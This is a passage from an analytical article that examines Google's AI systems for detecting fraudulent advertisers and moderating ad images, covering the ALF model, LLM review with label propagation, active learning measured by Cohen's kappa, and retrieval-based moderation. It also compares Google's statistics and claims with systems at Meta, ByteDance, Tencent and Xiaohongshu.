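Before we look at any signs, the odds of fraud are 1 to 99. Each sign multiplies the odds by its ratio. A new account alone makes them 4 to 99, or about a 4% chance, and no single sign raises the chance of fraud to 10%. All four together multiply the odds by 4 × 10 × 8 × 5 = 1,600, which makes them 1,600 to 99, or a 94% chance.

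The boot shop has just opened, has a new website and sells well-known brands. It has three of the four signs, so the same calculation gives a 76% chance that it is a fraud.

That number is too high because multiplying the ratios assumes that the signs are unrelated within each group. Honest businesses often set up a website and an ad account in the same month. If 25% of honest advertisers with a new account also have a new domain, instead of 5%, the domain's ratio falls from 10 to 2 and the chance that the shop is a fraud falls to 39%. A system has to learn which signs often appear together, or it will suspend a lot of honest new businesses.

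At 39%, asking the shop for identification makes more sense, because suspending it would usually be a mistake and ignoring the warning would be careless. Rajagopalan and colleagues designed their model, ALF, for such decisions. Its probabilities are supposed to be calibrated, meaning that about 40% of the advertisers it rates at 40% should turn out to be fraudulent. Other software can then use the probability to choose between suspending an account and asking for ID.

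ALF is the best-documented system of this kind at Google. Its engineers first trained it on more than 100 million daily snapshots of advertisers, without labels showing which ones were bad. Each snapshot combines account data, such as age and billing details, with embeddings of the advertiser's text, images and videos. ALF learned to reconstruct altered snapshots and match them with the originals. The engineers then trained it on labeled violations. Because fraudsters can hide a few bad ads among many harmless ones, ALF analyzes a selection of ads, and the engineers keep the selection rules secret.

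Google uses ALF to find fraudulent advertisers. The paper compares it with the model it replaced on three unnamed policies:

| | Precision before | Precision with ALF | Recall before | Recall with ALF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy A | 95.3% | 99.8% | 85.7% | 92.4% |
| Policy B | 80% | 88% | 35% | 37% |
| Policy C | 99.2% | 99.5% | 21% | 64% |

ALF did better on every measure, but under Policy B it still misses 63% of the violators, and 12% of the advertisers it flags are innocent. Its recall figures are probably optimistic, since they leave out violators that Google never identified.

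ALF is a separate model from Gemini. It has about 322 million parameters, which is tiny for a modern AI model, and takes 29 milliseconds to assess an advertiser on ordinary processors. Its engineers ruled out large generative models as too expensive at Google's scale.

They also tested how much each kind of information contributes, using a score that averages precision over all levels of recall, where 1 is perfect. For financial fraud, such as paying with stolen credit cards, ALF scored 0.91 with all the information, 0.90 with account data alone, and 0.45 with only the content of the ads and websites. Content made more difference for phishing and other harm to users, where adding it to the account data raised the score from 0.63 to 0.67.

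So account data mattered most in both cases, and a language model's ability to read an ad carefully may matter less for catching fraud than Google's publicity suggests. Some of the improvement Google credits to Gemini could have come from ALF. Google doesn't say whether it counts ALF among its "Gemini-powered tools".

### The 80% fall in wrongful suspensions

Google's 2025 report, published in April 2026, says the company reduced incorrect advertiser suspensions by 80%. Google had already published that figure in November 2025, in *We've significantly improved the accuracy of advertiser account suspensions*. That article said the drop had happened over "the past several months" and credited clearer policies and better appeals as well as AI. The report gives the same figure for the whole year and credits only Gemini's understanding of intent.

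Google doesn't say how many suspensions were wrong to begin with, or whether the 80% drop was in the number of mistakes or in their rate, meaning the share of suspensions that were mistakes. The two measures differ because Google suspended far fewer accounts. An 80% drop in the number would mean a 69% drop in the rate, while an 80% drop in the rate would mean an 87% drop in the number.

The table shows what each reading would mean for three possible error rates in 2024, assuming that Google compared the two full years.

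| Error rate in 2024 | Wrongful suspensions in 2024 | In 2025, if the number fell 80% | In 2025, if the rate fell 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 392,000 | 78,000 | 50,000 |
| 5% | 1.96 million | 392,000 | 249,000 |
| 10% | 3.92 million | 784,000 | 498,000 |

Even after a large improvement, Google could still be wrongly suspending anywhere from tens of thousands to hundreds of thousands of accounts a year.

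Fewer mistaken suspensions probably explain only part of the overall drop of 14.3 million, although PPC Land presents greater precision as Google's explanation for it. By the same calculation, they could explain the whole drop only if more than 40% of the suspensions in 2024 were wrong. That is hard to believe, especially since Google closed most of those accounts before they had shown an ad. If 10% were wrong, fewer mistakes would explain less than a quarter of the drop.

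ALF's results show that the share of flags that are wrong can fall while the number of wrong flags rises. Suppose 100,000 advertisers violate Policy C. The old model would catch 21,000 of them and wrongly flag about 170 innocent advertisers. ALF would catch 64,000 and wrongly flag about 320. The share of wrong flags falls from 0.8% to 0.5%, yet almost twice as many innocent advertisers get flagged. *ALF* (Rajagopalan, Golestaneh and colleagues, 2026) claims a 90% reduction in false positives in its abstract on Google's research site, but the figures for the three policies don't all show a reduction that large.

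Google could also have reduced mistaken suspensions by requiring stronger evidence before suspending an account, though it would then miss some fraudsters. Suspending 36% fewer accounts at random would reduce mistakes by only 36%, but a higher threshold could reduce them further because it would prevent suspensions in the most doubtful cases. To show that its judgment improved, Google would need to publish how many fraudulent advertisers it missed each year.

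Google doesn't explain how it determines that a suspension was incorrect. If it counts successful appeals, it would appear to make fewer mistakes by rejecting more appeals.

### What advertisers say about appeals

Google also announced in November 2025 that it handles appeals 70% faster and resolves 99% of them within 24 hours. PPC Land reports that appeals used to take days or weeks. If "70% faster" means the average time fell by 70%, and nearly all appeals now take less than a day, then the old average was probably under three and a half days. Some advertisers must have waited much longer, but such waits must not have been typical.

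A resolved appeal may have been rejected, and Google doesn't publish how many succeed. StubGroup (2025), a company that helps advertisers get their accounts back, responded that online forums were still full of complaints and that many advertisers now get fast but unhelpful rejections. StubGroup earns money from suspensions, so it has a reason to say the problem persists. Forum complaints also can't show whether mistakes have become rarer, because even a small error rate would leave many people to complain.

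Google concedes part of the criticism. Search Engine Journal (2025) reports that Ginny Marvin, who represents Google Ads to advertisers, acknowledged that broad filters had caught many compliant advertisers and that appeals were often long and unclear. Google's liaison account called one online criticism of the announcement "very fair feedback", according to Briefly's *Google Ads Improves Advertiser Suspension*. In the same reply, Google said that specialist teams review accounts by hand and that the support agents advertisers talk to don't make those decisions. That separation may explain some of the frustration.

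Google has since made some appeals harder. On 21 July 2026, it stopped letting advertisers appeal policy decisions more than six months old from inside their accounts. Google announced the change the same day (PPC Land, 2026). Its *Fix a disapproved ad or appeal a policy decision* directs these advertisers to customer support instead. For example, a shop that reopens last December's Christmas campaign in September can no longer use its account to appeal an ad disapproval from that December.

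### What verification can and can't do

Google began verifying advertisers' identities in 2020, and its methods depend on the business. Sharma said at the briefing Mir attended that Google can check a flower shop against Street View images, but may need documents from a financial regulator to verify an online-only bank.

Verification helps most after a suspension, because Google can recognize a banned scammer's identity documents and close any new account that uses them. Without verification, the scammer needs little more than a new email address to start again. Verification also makes fake identities more expensive to use, because each one works only until Google catches an account attached to it.

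If Google wrongly suspends one of a company's five accounts, it may also suspend the other four because they share identity documents. Avoiding that one error would prevent all five suspensions, which is another reason why a large percentage fall in wrongful suspensions needn't mean that Google makes far fewer bad decisions. Google says it automatically reinstates the linked accounts once the appeal for the original account succeeds.

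Verification establishes who an advertiser is but reveals little about whether its offer is honest. A registered company with a real director can still sell a worthless investment course. Other advertisers may lie about who they are. Google's *Updates to policy information related to Circumventing systems (November 2025)* (2025) added false verification documents to the examples of violations that lead to suspension. Google said this didn't change how it enforces the policy, so the update clarified an existing penalty without making forgeries easier to detect.

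Scammers can also skip the check by stealing the password to an account that has already passed it. A hijacked account comes with a verified name, years of history and a record of paid bills, so it has none of the warning signs in the earlier calculation. A sudden change gives it away, as when a florist starts advertising cryptocurrency. ALF evaluates advertisers from daily snapshots, and Rajagopalan and colleagues list better tracking of changes over time as future work.

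## Reviewing 400 million image ads with a language model

A person or a program has to look at a photo to tell whether it is too explicit for a family website, and Google collects hundreds of millions of ad images a month. An advertiser's account history can help expose a fraudster, but it can't replace this check.

*Scaling Up LLM Reviews for Google Ads Content Moderation*, by Qiao, Dogra and colleagues, describes how Google had a large model review a tiny fraction of these images and then copied its decisions to similar ones. The paper came out in early 2024 and cites PaLM 2 and PaLI-X, two Google models that came before Gemini. It covers only image ads under the "Non-Family Safe" policy on sexual content, the same policy Wallace and colleagues used for their test.

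### What it costs to ask about every ad

The engineers wanted to find violations in all of Google's ad traffic before any ad entered an auction. They considered it impractical to show every image to a large model that can interpret pictures, which would have been the simplest method, because it would take too much computing power. People couldn't review every image either. At ten seconds each, 400 million images would take 1.1 million hours, a month's work for about 7,000 reviewers. Even collecting enough human labels to train a small classifier, which would need less computing power, would have been expensive.

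Qiao and colleagues don't give a price, but *WebOverlay* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) calculates what using commercial models to spot pop-ups that cover web pages would cost. The prices are for one image, a short question and a very short answer, as of October 2026. The last two columns multiply them by the numbers of images in Google's pipeline.

| Model | Per million images | 400 million images | 400,000 images |
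|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | $311 | $124,400 | $124 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | $381 | $152,400 | $152 |
| GPT-4o | $2,235 | $894,000 | $894 |

Google could easily pay $124,400 a month. Asking a separate question for each of the 16 policies in the Ads Safety Report would raise the bill to about $2 million, and including the full text of each policy would raise it further, but Google doesn't pay list prices for its own models. So cost probably no longer rules out checking every image with a small model.

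In *GMP* (2026), a content moderation benchmark, the largest models, such as GPT-5, tended to score near the top, but they could be too expensive and slow for real-time use. Mid-sized models could handle most routine content.

### From 400 million images to 400,000

Google's pipeline first looks for images that might break the policy. It compares the embeddings of images with those of known violations, which people or earlier models have labeled. An image becomes a candidate if it is within a set distance of a known violation or comes from an account that has broken the policy before.

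In some cases the pipeline also uses scores from older classifiers. A classifier that is too inaccurate to block ads can still flag them for review, because a false alarm only adds one review by the large model.

Next, the software removes duplicates. It drops images that the large model reviewed on an earlier day, then extra copies within the current batch. It also drops images that already have a label or that advertisers no longer use.

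Then it takes a varied sample of the remaining images. If 600 of 1,000 candidates were versions of the same photo, a random sample would consist mostly of that photo. The engineers' method instead tries to pick images that together resemble as many of the others as possible, so one version can represent all 600.

The large model first receives images at this stage. Its accuracy depended on the wording of the question, so Google's policy experts tried several versions on a small set of labeled images. One example in the paper is "Does the image contain sexually suggestive content?" Software converts the model's answer into a yes or a no.

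The engineers improved the best question with soft-prompt tuning. A model converts each piece of a prompt into a list of numbers before processing it. In soft-prompt tuning, engineers add a few extra lists that don't correspond to any words, and a training program adjusts them until the model gets more of the labeled examples right. The model itself stays the same. Google has to do this work only once per policy.

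Finally, the pipeline copies the model's labels to near-duplicates, a step called label propagation. It stores some of the images the model labeled and gives the same label to any new image that closely matches one of them, without another review. All labeled images also go back to the start of the pipeline, where they help find the next round of candidates. This feedback loop gradually extends the model's coverage to images unlike the original ones.

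### Ten ads for a nursing bra

Suppose a shop uploads ten image ads for a nursing bra that all comply with the policy. Ads 1 to 3 use the same file. Ads 4 to 9 show the same photo with a different crop, background or button. Ad 10 shows the bra folded on a table. Google has never penalized the shop, but it once disapproved a lingerie ad with a similar pose.

| Step | What happens | Images awaiting review |
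|---|---|---|
| Candidate selection | Ads 1 to 9 resemble the lingerie ad, and ad 10 doesn't | 9 |
| Duplicate removal | One copy of the file shared by ads 1, 2 and 3 stays | 7 |
| Sampling | Ad 1 stands in for the other versions | 1 |
| Model review | The model answers the question about ad 1 | 0 |
| Label propagation | Ads 2 to 9 get the same label as ad 1 | 0 |

If the model correctly answers "no", Google has settled nine cases for the price of one.

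If the model wrongly answers "yes", the shop loses nine ads to one mistake, while ad 10 keeps running. When the shop uploads an eleventh version with a new background, the software matches it to the stored image and blocks that too. It also blocks ads from any other shop that uses the same stock photo. The feedback loop then sends the model more photos of nursing bras to review as possible violations, but if the model has misclassified one nursing bra, it will probably misclassify others.

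Copying labels doesn't necessarily increase the average number of mistakes. If the model is wrong about 5% of such images, nine separate reviews would produce 0.45 wrong decisions on average, and so would one review applied to all nine, although its mistakes would come nine at a time. Copying does add mistakes when a small difference between the ads matters, for instance if ad 7 has a sexual slogan and the others don't.

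A wrong "no" can also spread to the other versions of an ad. If the ten ads were for pornography and the model cleared ad 1, the other nine could run too. The pipeline skips images the model has already reviewed, so it wouldn't normally check ad 1 again.

The engineers say that only images labeled by the model itself can pass their labels on to similar images. Without this limit, a label could spread from one image to a similar one, and from there to another, until it reached an image that looked nothing like the first.

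A mistake may be harder to correct than to make. The Oversight Board's *Colombian police cartoon* (2022) describes how Meta wrongly added a cartoon about police violence to a bank of banned images, and its software then removed the cartoon wherever people had posted it. The Board, which reviews Meta's moderation decisions, found that 215 users appealed and 98% of them won, but each successful appeal restored only one post. Meta left the cartoon in the bank until the Board took up the case.

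The Board recommended a time limit for removing wrongly banked images and asked Meta to publish error rates for each policy. Meta says in *Oversight Board Selects a Case Regarding a Comment with a Cartoon* that it was testing a "hygiene sweep" that uses appeals to find the causes of wrongful removals. Qiao and colleagues don't explain how Google withdraws a wrong label, or whether a successful appeal for ad 1 would also restore the other eight ads.

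### What the pipeline found

The engineers ran the pipeline on 400 million ad images from the previous 30 days. Selection, duplicate removal and sampling reduced these to about 400,000, or 0.1%, for the model to review. Label propagation then doubled the number of ads labeled as violations.

The pipeline labeled roughly twice as many images as an older classifier that didn't use a large language model, with higher precision, though Qiao and colleagues don't publish either system's precision. They also report twice the recall, but without the older classifier's recall, we can't tell whether the pipeline found, for example, about 40% of the violations (up from 20%) or about 90% (up from 45%).

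At most 0.2% of the 400 million images can have received a positive label, counting one ad per image. Even if all 400,000 reviewed images broke the rule, doubling that number would give only 800,000 violations. The paper doesn't report how many of the other images were copies of ones the model had cleared and how many had never looked suspicious enough to check.

The second group is the pipeline's main weakness. A new kind of explicit image from an account with a clean record might not resemble any known violation, in which case it would never reach the large model. Sampling for variety doesn't help, because the software samples only from the candidates.

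Huang and colleagues measured how much a lightweight first filter can miss by putting an older pop-up detector in front of their main model. When the detector sent 47% of the pages to the main model, it missed 31% of the pop-ups. To catch 95% of the pop-ups, it had to send 89% of the pages, which hardly reduced the main model's work. Google's filter may well be much better, since it can use known violations and account histories, and explicit ads are probably rarer than pop-ups. But it also discards far more, and Qiao and colleagues don't report how many violations it misses.

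The most useful result is that the pipeline "helped remove more than 15% of the policy-violating impressions" among image ads under this policy. Unlike the totals in Google's yearly reports, this figure measures impressions. The reduction is substantial for one new system, but the engineers don't say how they counted the violating impressions or whether other systems removed any of the rest.

### Describing a violation in words

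A pipeline that searches for images similar to known violations needs examples of those violations, and Google may have few or none when it writes a new rule. In December 2024, Luo, Qiao and colleagues published a method that instead searches for images matching a written description (*Zero-Shot Image Moderation in Google Ads with LLM-Assisted Textual Descriptions*, 2025).

This works because some neural networks can place text and images in the same embedding space. The phrase "a man smoking a cigar" is close to a photo of one, so software can compare the two directly. Qiao and colleagues had already found that embeddings combining different types of content worked better in their pipeline than embeddings of a single type.

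Policy experts write the descriptions with help from a language model, which suggests cases they may have overlooked and breaks complicated rules into simpler visual signs. It can also write captions for images that people have labeled as violations.

Each description then goes through two checks. First, an expert looks at images that match it and marks it as "in-scope" if it describes a violation or "out-of-scope" if it doesn't. Second, software compares it with images whose correct labels Google already knows. The system deletes in-scope descriptions that often match harmless images and out-of-scope descriptions that often match violations.

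When a new ad arrives, the software counts how many descriptions of each kind match its image. Suppose Google requires a lead of three matches for an automatic decision about tobacco:

- A cigar lounge's ad matches six in-scope descriptions and no out-of-scope ones, so the software flags it.
- The boot shop's photo of hikers around a campfire matches one in-scope description of smoke and four out-of-scope descriptions of campfires and hot drinks, so the software clears it.
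- A clinic's ad with a crushed cigarette and the words "Quit today" matches four in-scope and three out-of-scope descriptions. The lead is too small, so the image goes to a language model, and if the model isn't confident, a person decides.

The system then copies violation labels to visually similar images, as in the earlier pipeline. It doesn't need a new classifier for each policy, so Google can enforce a new rule as soon as experts have written and checked the descriptions. Training a classifier on a small number of expert labels is another way to save work.

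Luo and colleagues tested the system on tobacco images and compared it with an existing classifier. People checked the results.

| | New system | Existing classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | 90.8% | 89.1% |
| Relative recall | 63.4% | 48.2% |
| Extra violations found, relative to the other system's total | 107.3% | 57.3% |

The difference in precision is small, and the engineers don't say how many images they tested, so it could be due to chance.

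Relative recall is the share of violations that one system found, out of those found by any of the tested systems. It ignores violations that they all missed. Out of every 100 violations counted this way, the new system found about 63 and the old one about 48, with about 11 found by both. The new system found about 52 that the old one missed, and the old one found about 37 that the new one missed. Google would therefore have missed those 37 if it had replaced the old classifier instead of using both.

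The small overlap also suggests that both systems missed many violations. If two proofreaders work separately and find mostly different typos, there are probably many more in the text. The standard estimate multiplies the two totals and divides by the overlap:

estimated violations = (63.4 × 48.2) ÷ 11.6 ≈ 263

By this estimate, the two systems missed about 163 violations for every 100 they found, and the new system's true recall was about 24%. The calculation assumes that an ad found by one system is neither more nor less likely to be found by the other. The 24% is too low if the systems specialize in different kinds of tobacco ads, and too high if both mainly find the obvious ones. In either case, the 63.4% is not the share of all tobacco ads that Google caught.

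The engineers say the approach removed millions of policy-violating ads. Neither paper tests its method on scams, which are often harder to see in an image than tobacco or nudity.

A newer alternative is to give a model the whole policy instead of matching images to short descriptions. In *Open-Domain Safety Policy Construction* (2026), a model reads the written rules along with the ad's text and image and decides whether the ad complies. *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (Majumdar, Paul and colleagues, 2026) compares models that follow written rules with models that learn from past decisions. On posts from the social network Bluesky, the two approaches worked about equally well at their best. They reached an F1 score, which combines precision and recall, of 0.60 on random posts, compared with 0.22 for Bluesky's own system. Even at 0.60, a system with equal precision and recall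 would miss four of every ten violations.

### How newer systems differ

*Filter-And-Refine* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar system at TikTok, which compares new videos with a bank of known violations and filters out 97.5% of the videos before a large model sees any. This reduced computation to 1.5% of what reviewing every video would have required. The engineers acknowledge that the filter can miss violations.

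Less than a year later, TikTok's parent company, ByteDance, reported running a language model on every video. *UNIVID* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a model with 7 billion parameters that writes a caption for each video. Other software uses the captions to decide which videos need a closer look. ByteDance puts the cost at about $180 per million videos, so 400 million would cost about $72,000. The model replaced more than 1,000 classifiers that each enforced a single policy. It processes only sampled frames, so it can miss a violation that appears briefly.

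ByteDance also uses past violations differently from Google's 2024 pipeline. For hard cases, its software finds the three most similar entries in a collection of about 100,000 past violations and adds them to the model's prompt, but the model still decides whether the new video is a violation. A wrong entry could mislead the model, but it wouldn't automatically cause every near-duplicate to be labeled a violation, as it would in the nursing bra example.

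*ARGUS* (Ji, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes how Tencent changed the order of its ad review. A first check rejects some ads at once, and a model with 8 billion parameters reviews all the others, so a violation doesn't escape review by the model just because it looks unlike earlier ones. People check a sample of the results.

Ji and colleagues were mainly concerned with old labels that no longer fit the rules. Google has this problem too, because it often changes its policies. An ad it approved last year might break a policy introduced this year, and copying the old approval to similar ads would repeat the error. Tencent uses one model to make the case that an old ad breaks the new rule, another to make the case that it doesn't, and a third to decide. It then trains its ad-review model on the corrected labels.

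In a live test on a small part of Tencent's traffic, the new reviewer reduced the violation leakage rate from 1.42% to 0.92%, as measured by human experts who rechecked ads. False alarms fell slightly, from 0.35% to 0.32%. The old and new reviewers used the same underlying model, so the improvement came from better training and not from adding a language model.

Meta has tested a way to detect ads that promise one thing and link to another, which image matching can't do. *Summarize, Judge, Refine* (Ahmed, Qin and Huang, 2026) uses one model to summarize the ad and its landing page, and a second to compare the summaries under a written policy. The method did almost as well when all its training examples of misleading ads were synthetic, which would help with new rules. The test used stored ads, and running two models costs more than running one.

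Ahmed and colleagues cite Google's 2024 pipeline as closely related work but object that extending such systems to new policies requires retraining. The objection is only partly fair, because Google's engineers needed a new prompt for each policy but didn't have to retrain the whole model.

Google hasn't said which parts of its two published systems it still uses, and it doesn't mention either system in its April 2026 post about Gemini. Qiao and colleagues planned to extend their pipeline to videos, text and landing pages. Mir reported that Sharma described a "ground-up" redesign, so some parts may be gone. I expect Google to drop duplicate removal and the reuse of decisions last, because they would save money with any model.

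## Training ad classifiers on a few hundred expert labels

A classifier needs enough past decisions to learn from. Lennox wrote in 2024 that Google's older machine learning models often relied on "hundreds of thousands, if not millions" of examples of rule-breaking ads.

Such examples are hard to collect because most ads are fine. *Achieving 10,000x training data reduction with high-fidelity labels* (Krause and Chang, 2025), by two members of Google's ads team, describes a method that needs less training data. It puts clickbait at less than 1% of ad traffic. Even at 1%, reviewers would have to check 10 million randomly chosen ads to find 100,000 examples. At ten seconds per ad, that is about 28,000 hours of work for one rule.

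### Why old labels stop being right

Google made 31 policy updates in 2023 and 35 in 2025. Its public log for 2025 has about 75 entries because it also includes clarifications and changes to help pages. Twenty-one of the entries concern gambling, often in a single place such as Nigeria or Missouri.

As Tencent found, a policy change can make old labels wrong. Google's *Updates to Misrepresentation policy (September 2025)* (2025) describes one such change. From 28 October, advertisers offering a free trial had to state how long it lasted and that they would charge the user when it ended. If a hiking app's ad said only "Try it free", an approval from September would be out of date by November. Google announced the change five weeks before enforcement began and allowed about four more weeks for full enforcement, which left little time to collect 100,000 new labels.

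The same update forbids some conduct that no ad would reveal, such as a locksmith threatening to leave unless the customer pays more than the quoted price. The locksmith's ad may look exactly like an honest one, so more labeled ads wouldn't help a classifier detect it.

Scams change too, and without five weeks' notice. Lennox describes promoters of get-rich-quick schemes who rewrite their ads around whatever financial product is new.

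Even when a rule stays the same, people can read it differently. Google's *Clickbait ads* policy forbids ads that claim to reveal secrets about a product and ads that pressure people to buy something to avoid harm. Two careful reviewers could disagree about whether a boot shop breaks the first rule with "The secret to dry feet", or whether a smoke alarm company breaks the second with "Don't wait for a fire".

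### Sending the most confusing ads to experts

Krause and Chang's method is a form of active learning, in which software chooses the examples that people should label. It works like this for clickbait:

1. A language model with no special training for the task gets a description of clickbait and the question "Is this ad clickbait?" It labels a large collection of ads, and misses a lot of clickbait.
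2. Software sorts the ads into clusters of similar ones, separately for those labeled clickbait and those labeled benign. Where a clickbait cluster overlaps a benign one, the model may be confused.
3. In each overlap, the software looks for ads that are very similar but have opposite labels.
4. Experts judge these pairs. If there are too many, the software gives priority to pairs that cover a wider range of ads.
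5. The software randomly divides the experts' labels into two sets. One is for fine-tuning, which means training the existing model a little further. The other is for measuring how well the model agrees with the experts.
6. The fine-tuned model goes through the same cycle. The process ends when the model agrees with the experts as well as they agree with each other, or when its agreement stops rising.

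For example, the first model might label "You won't believe how dry these boots are" as clickbait and "You'll be amazed how dry these boots are" as benign. The ads are so similar that one label is probably wrong, and an expert's labels for both would show the model where to draw the line between clickbait and benign ads. Labeling a plumber's ordinary ad would teach the model almost nothing, because it already gets such ads right.

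The method can still miss a new kind of clickbait. If the first model confidently approves every example, there may be no similar ad with the opposite label, in which case the experts will never see one. Google's image pipeline has a related problem because it searches near violations Google already knows about. Having experts also check some randomly chosen ads would help, but they would need to check many to find a rare violation.

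### Measuring agreement with Cohen's kappa

Precision and recall require a correct answer for every ad. Krause and Chang don't assume that one exists, because even policy experts disagree about some ads. They use Cohen's kappa instead, which measures how far two raters agree beyond what chance would produce:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) ÷ (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the share of ads on which the raters agree, and pₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each rater uses each label. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance.

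Suppose two experts judge the same 100 ads:

| | Expert B: clickbait | Expert B: benign | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert A: clickbait | 35 | 5 | 40 |
| Expert A: benign | 5 | 55 | 60 |
| Total | 40 | 60 | 100 |

They agree on 90 ads, so pₒ is 0.90. If each expert picked 40 ads at random, both would say "clickbait" 16% of the time (0.4 × 0.4) and "benign" 36% of the time (0.6 × 0.6). That makes pₑ 0.52:

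κ = (0.90 − 0.52) ÷ (1 − 0.52) ≈ 0.79

Now suppose each expert calls only five of the 100 ads clickbait, and they never choose the same one. They still agree on 90 ads, but pₑ is now 0.905 and kappa is about −0.05. The experts agree 90% of the time without agreeing on a single violation, which matters for ads because violations are rare.

The values in between have no standard interpretation. Krause and Chang write that a kappa above 0.8 is widely considered exceptionally good and one above 0.4 generally acceptable. *Evaluating inter-rater reliability*, an article about a medical test, describes a stricter scale by the researcher McHugh, in which 0.40 to 0.59 is "weak" and 0.21 to 0.39 is "minimal".

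### What the experiment found

Krause and Chang tested the method on two small models, Gemini Nano-1 with 1.8 billion parameters and Gemini Nano-2 with 3.25 billion. They trained each model on two tasks, one easier and one harder. For comparison, they also trained each model on about 100,000 labels per task from crowd workers, who aren't policy experts.

The table shows how closely each rater agreed with the experts. The numbers in parentheses convert kappa into agreements per 100 ads, assuming each rater flags 40, which is close to the share of violations in the expert-labeled sets.

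| Compared with the experts | Easier task | Harder task |
|---|---|---|
| Other experts | 0.81 (91) | 0.78 (89) |
| Crowd workers | 0.59 (80) | 0.41 (72) |
| Larger model, crowd labels | 0.36 (69) | 0.23 (63) |
| Larger model, expert labels | 0.56 (79) | 0.38 (70) |
| Smaller model, crowd labels | 0.24 (64) | 0.13 (58) |
| Smaller model, expert labels | 0.25 (64) | 0.13 (58) |

The larger model improved a lot on both tasks. With a few hundred expert labels, it agreed with the experts almost as closely as the crowd workers did. The smaller model didn't improve, perhaps because it was too small to learn the distinctions, but it did just as well with far fewer labels.

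A program that labeled every ad benign would match the experts on 60 of these 100 ads and have a kappa of 0. By that standard, even the larger model didn't learn much about the harder task from 100,000 crowd labels.

The reduction in labels is large but smaller than the 10,000-fold figure in the title. The models learned from 250 to 450 expert-labeled examples, about 220 to 400 times fewer than 100,000. Krause and Chang call this three orders of magnitude, which would be 1,000 times. The title's figure refers to larger models that Google uses in production, and Krause and Chang give no kappa scores for those.

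The difference is even smaller if we count only violations. About 5% of the crowd-labeled ads, or 5,000, were violations, compared with about 40% of the expert-labeled ads, or 100 to 180. So the new method used roughly 30 to 50 times fewer examples of violations.

The experiment also changed several things at once, because the new training sets had better labels, more confusing ads and a much higher share of violations. To find out which of these mattered, the engineers could have asked experts to label a random set of ads, or crowd workers to label the confusing pairs. Krause and Chang say that in their experience, expert labels reliably beat crowd labels only when the experts agree with each other at a kappa above 0.8. This suggests that label quality matters a lot, although the larger model also improved on the harder task, where the experts reached only 0.78.

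The test sets were small, with about 250 ads for the easier task and 150 for the harder one. The larger model scored 0.38 on the harder task, but by a rough calculation the true value could be anywhere from 0.23 to 0.53, a range that includes the 0.23 it scored with crowd labels. The improvement on the easier task is more convincing, because the same calculation gives a range of 0.45 to 0.67, well above the earlier 0.36.

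Google searches its traffic for borderline cases, while Meta's method for detecting misleading ads can generate them. Ahmed and colleagues gave a model honest ads and had it describe landing pages that would make them misleading, including some that were hard to tell from honest ones. The classifier reached an F1 score of 78.2% at recognizing honest ads, compared with 79.3% when its training data also included real misleading ads. Synthetic examples may not help with a kind of scam that the model can't generate.

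### What disagreement means for accurate enforcement

In its April 2026 post, Google says Gemini has a "level of nuance" that helps it tell a credible offer from a deceptive one. The kappa scores show why a claim like this needs a definition of accuracy.

On the easier task, two experts would disagree on 9 of 100 ads, while an expert and the larger model would disagree on 21. On the harder task, the two experts would disagree on 11 and the expert and the model on 30. The model therefore misjudged many ads that the experts agreed on, and a better model could avoid those mistakes.

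No model can resolve the experts' disagreement over the 9 or 11 ads. If Google disapproves one of these ads and the advertiser appeals, both the result and whether Google counts the disapproval as a mistake may depend on who reviews it. Google could make its decisions more consistent by asking several experts and going with the majority, but the minority wouldn't necessarily be wrong.

These scores don't measure how often Google's live system makes mistakes. Nano-1 and Nano-2 are small test models, and Google says it uses larger ones in production. The test also consisted of ads that the software had chosen because they were confusing. If 2% of all ads were that confusing, and a model disagreed with the experts on 21% of those and none of the others, it would disagree on 0.42% of all ads, or 4,200 per million.

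Kappa also doesn't distinguish between blocking legitimate ads and letting bad ones through, so a model with a kappa of 0.56 could be doing too much of either.

The 2025 Ads Safety Report doesn't give a kappa for agreement between Google's current system and its experts, or one for agreement among the experts. Google's claims about accuracy would be much easier to judge if it published both, for a random sample of ads as well as for confusing ones.

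### Looking up past cases

Fine-tuning on a few hundred examples is faster than fine-tuning on 100,000, but engineers still have to train, test and install a new model each time. *Google Ads Content Moderation with RAG* (Li, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to avoid this using retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which software adds similar past cases to the model's prompt. ByteDance uses the same technique for hard cases.

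Experts could label a few ads similar to the hiking app's "Try it free" ad as violations of the new pricing rule and add them to a library with the reasons for each label. When the app's ad arrives, the model's prompt includes those cases, so the model can follow the new decisions without retraining.

Li and colleagues say their system can enforce against a new violation pattern in "O(1) days", engineers' shorthand for a few days. They also say it generalizes better than traditional models, but their abstract gives no figures for this. The best evidence about such systems comes from other companies.

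*Class-RAG* (Chen, Shen and colleagues, 2024) describes a system at Meta for detecting unsafe requests to AI models. For each request, the system retrieves the two most similar safe examples and the two most similar unsafe ones from a library, and a language model with 8 billion parameters decides whether the request is unsafe. The engineers say changes to the library take effect within minutes to hours, while retraining takes days to weeks.

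The engineers tested this on requests unlike those the model had trained on. With its original library, the system scored 0.23 on the same kind of measure used earlier for ALF, where 1 is perfect. After the engineers added a second library of about 1,700 examples, the score rose to 0.79. Many of the new examples came from the same collection as the test requests, so the result shows that the system can quickly learn a new pattern once examples of it are added, but not that it would catch a pattern nobody has added.

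Software can also retrieve the policy text itself, as *Classification is a RAG problem* (2025) describes for hate speech. Editing that text can then change the model's decisions without retraining.

The most direct test of a rule change comes from the Chinese social network Xiaohongshu. In *Case as Judge* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2026), experts labeled 50,000 posts for hostility between men and women, using four levels of risk. New exceptions were then added to the policy, which changed the labels of 10,000 of those posts. The table shows average precision and recall before and after the change.

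| | Precision before | Precision after | Recall before | Recall after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voting by past cases | 84.6% | 82.9% | 83.9% | 82.8% |
| Class-RAG | 79.5% | 66.0% | 78.6% | 66.1% |
| Fine-tuned model | 77.2% | 65.1% | 76.6% | 65.6% |

In the system that did best, a language model summarizes the post and picks out suspicious phrases, but doesn't decide how to label it. The software searches a library of past cases for the 16 most similar, and each one that is similar enough counts as one vote for its current label. If none is similar enough, a person reviews the post. To change the policy, experts update the labels in the library.

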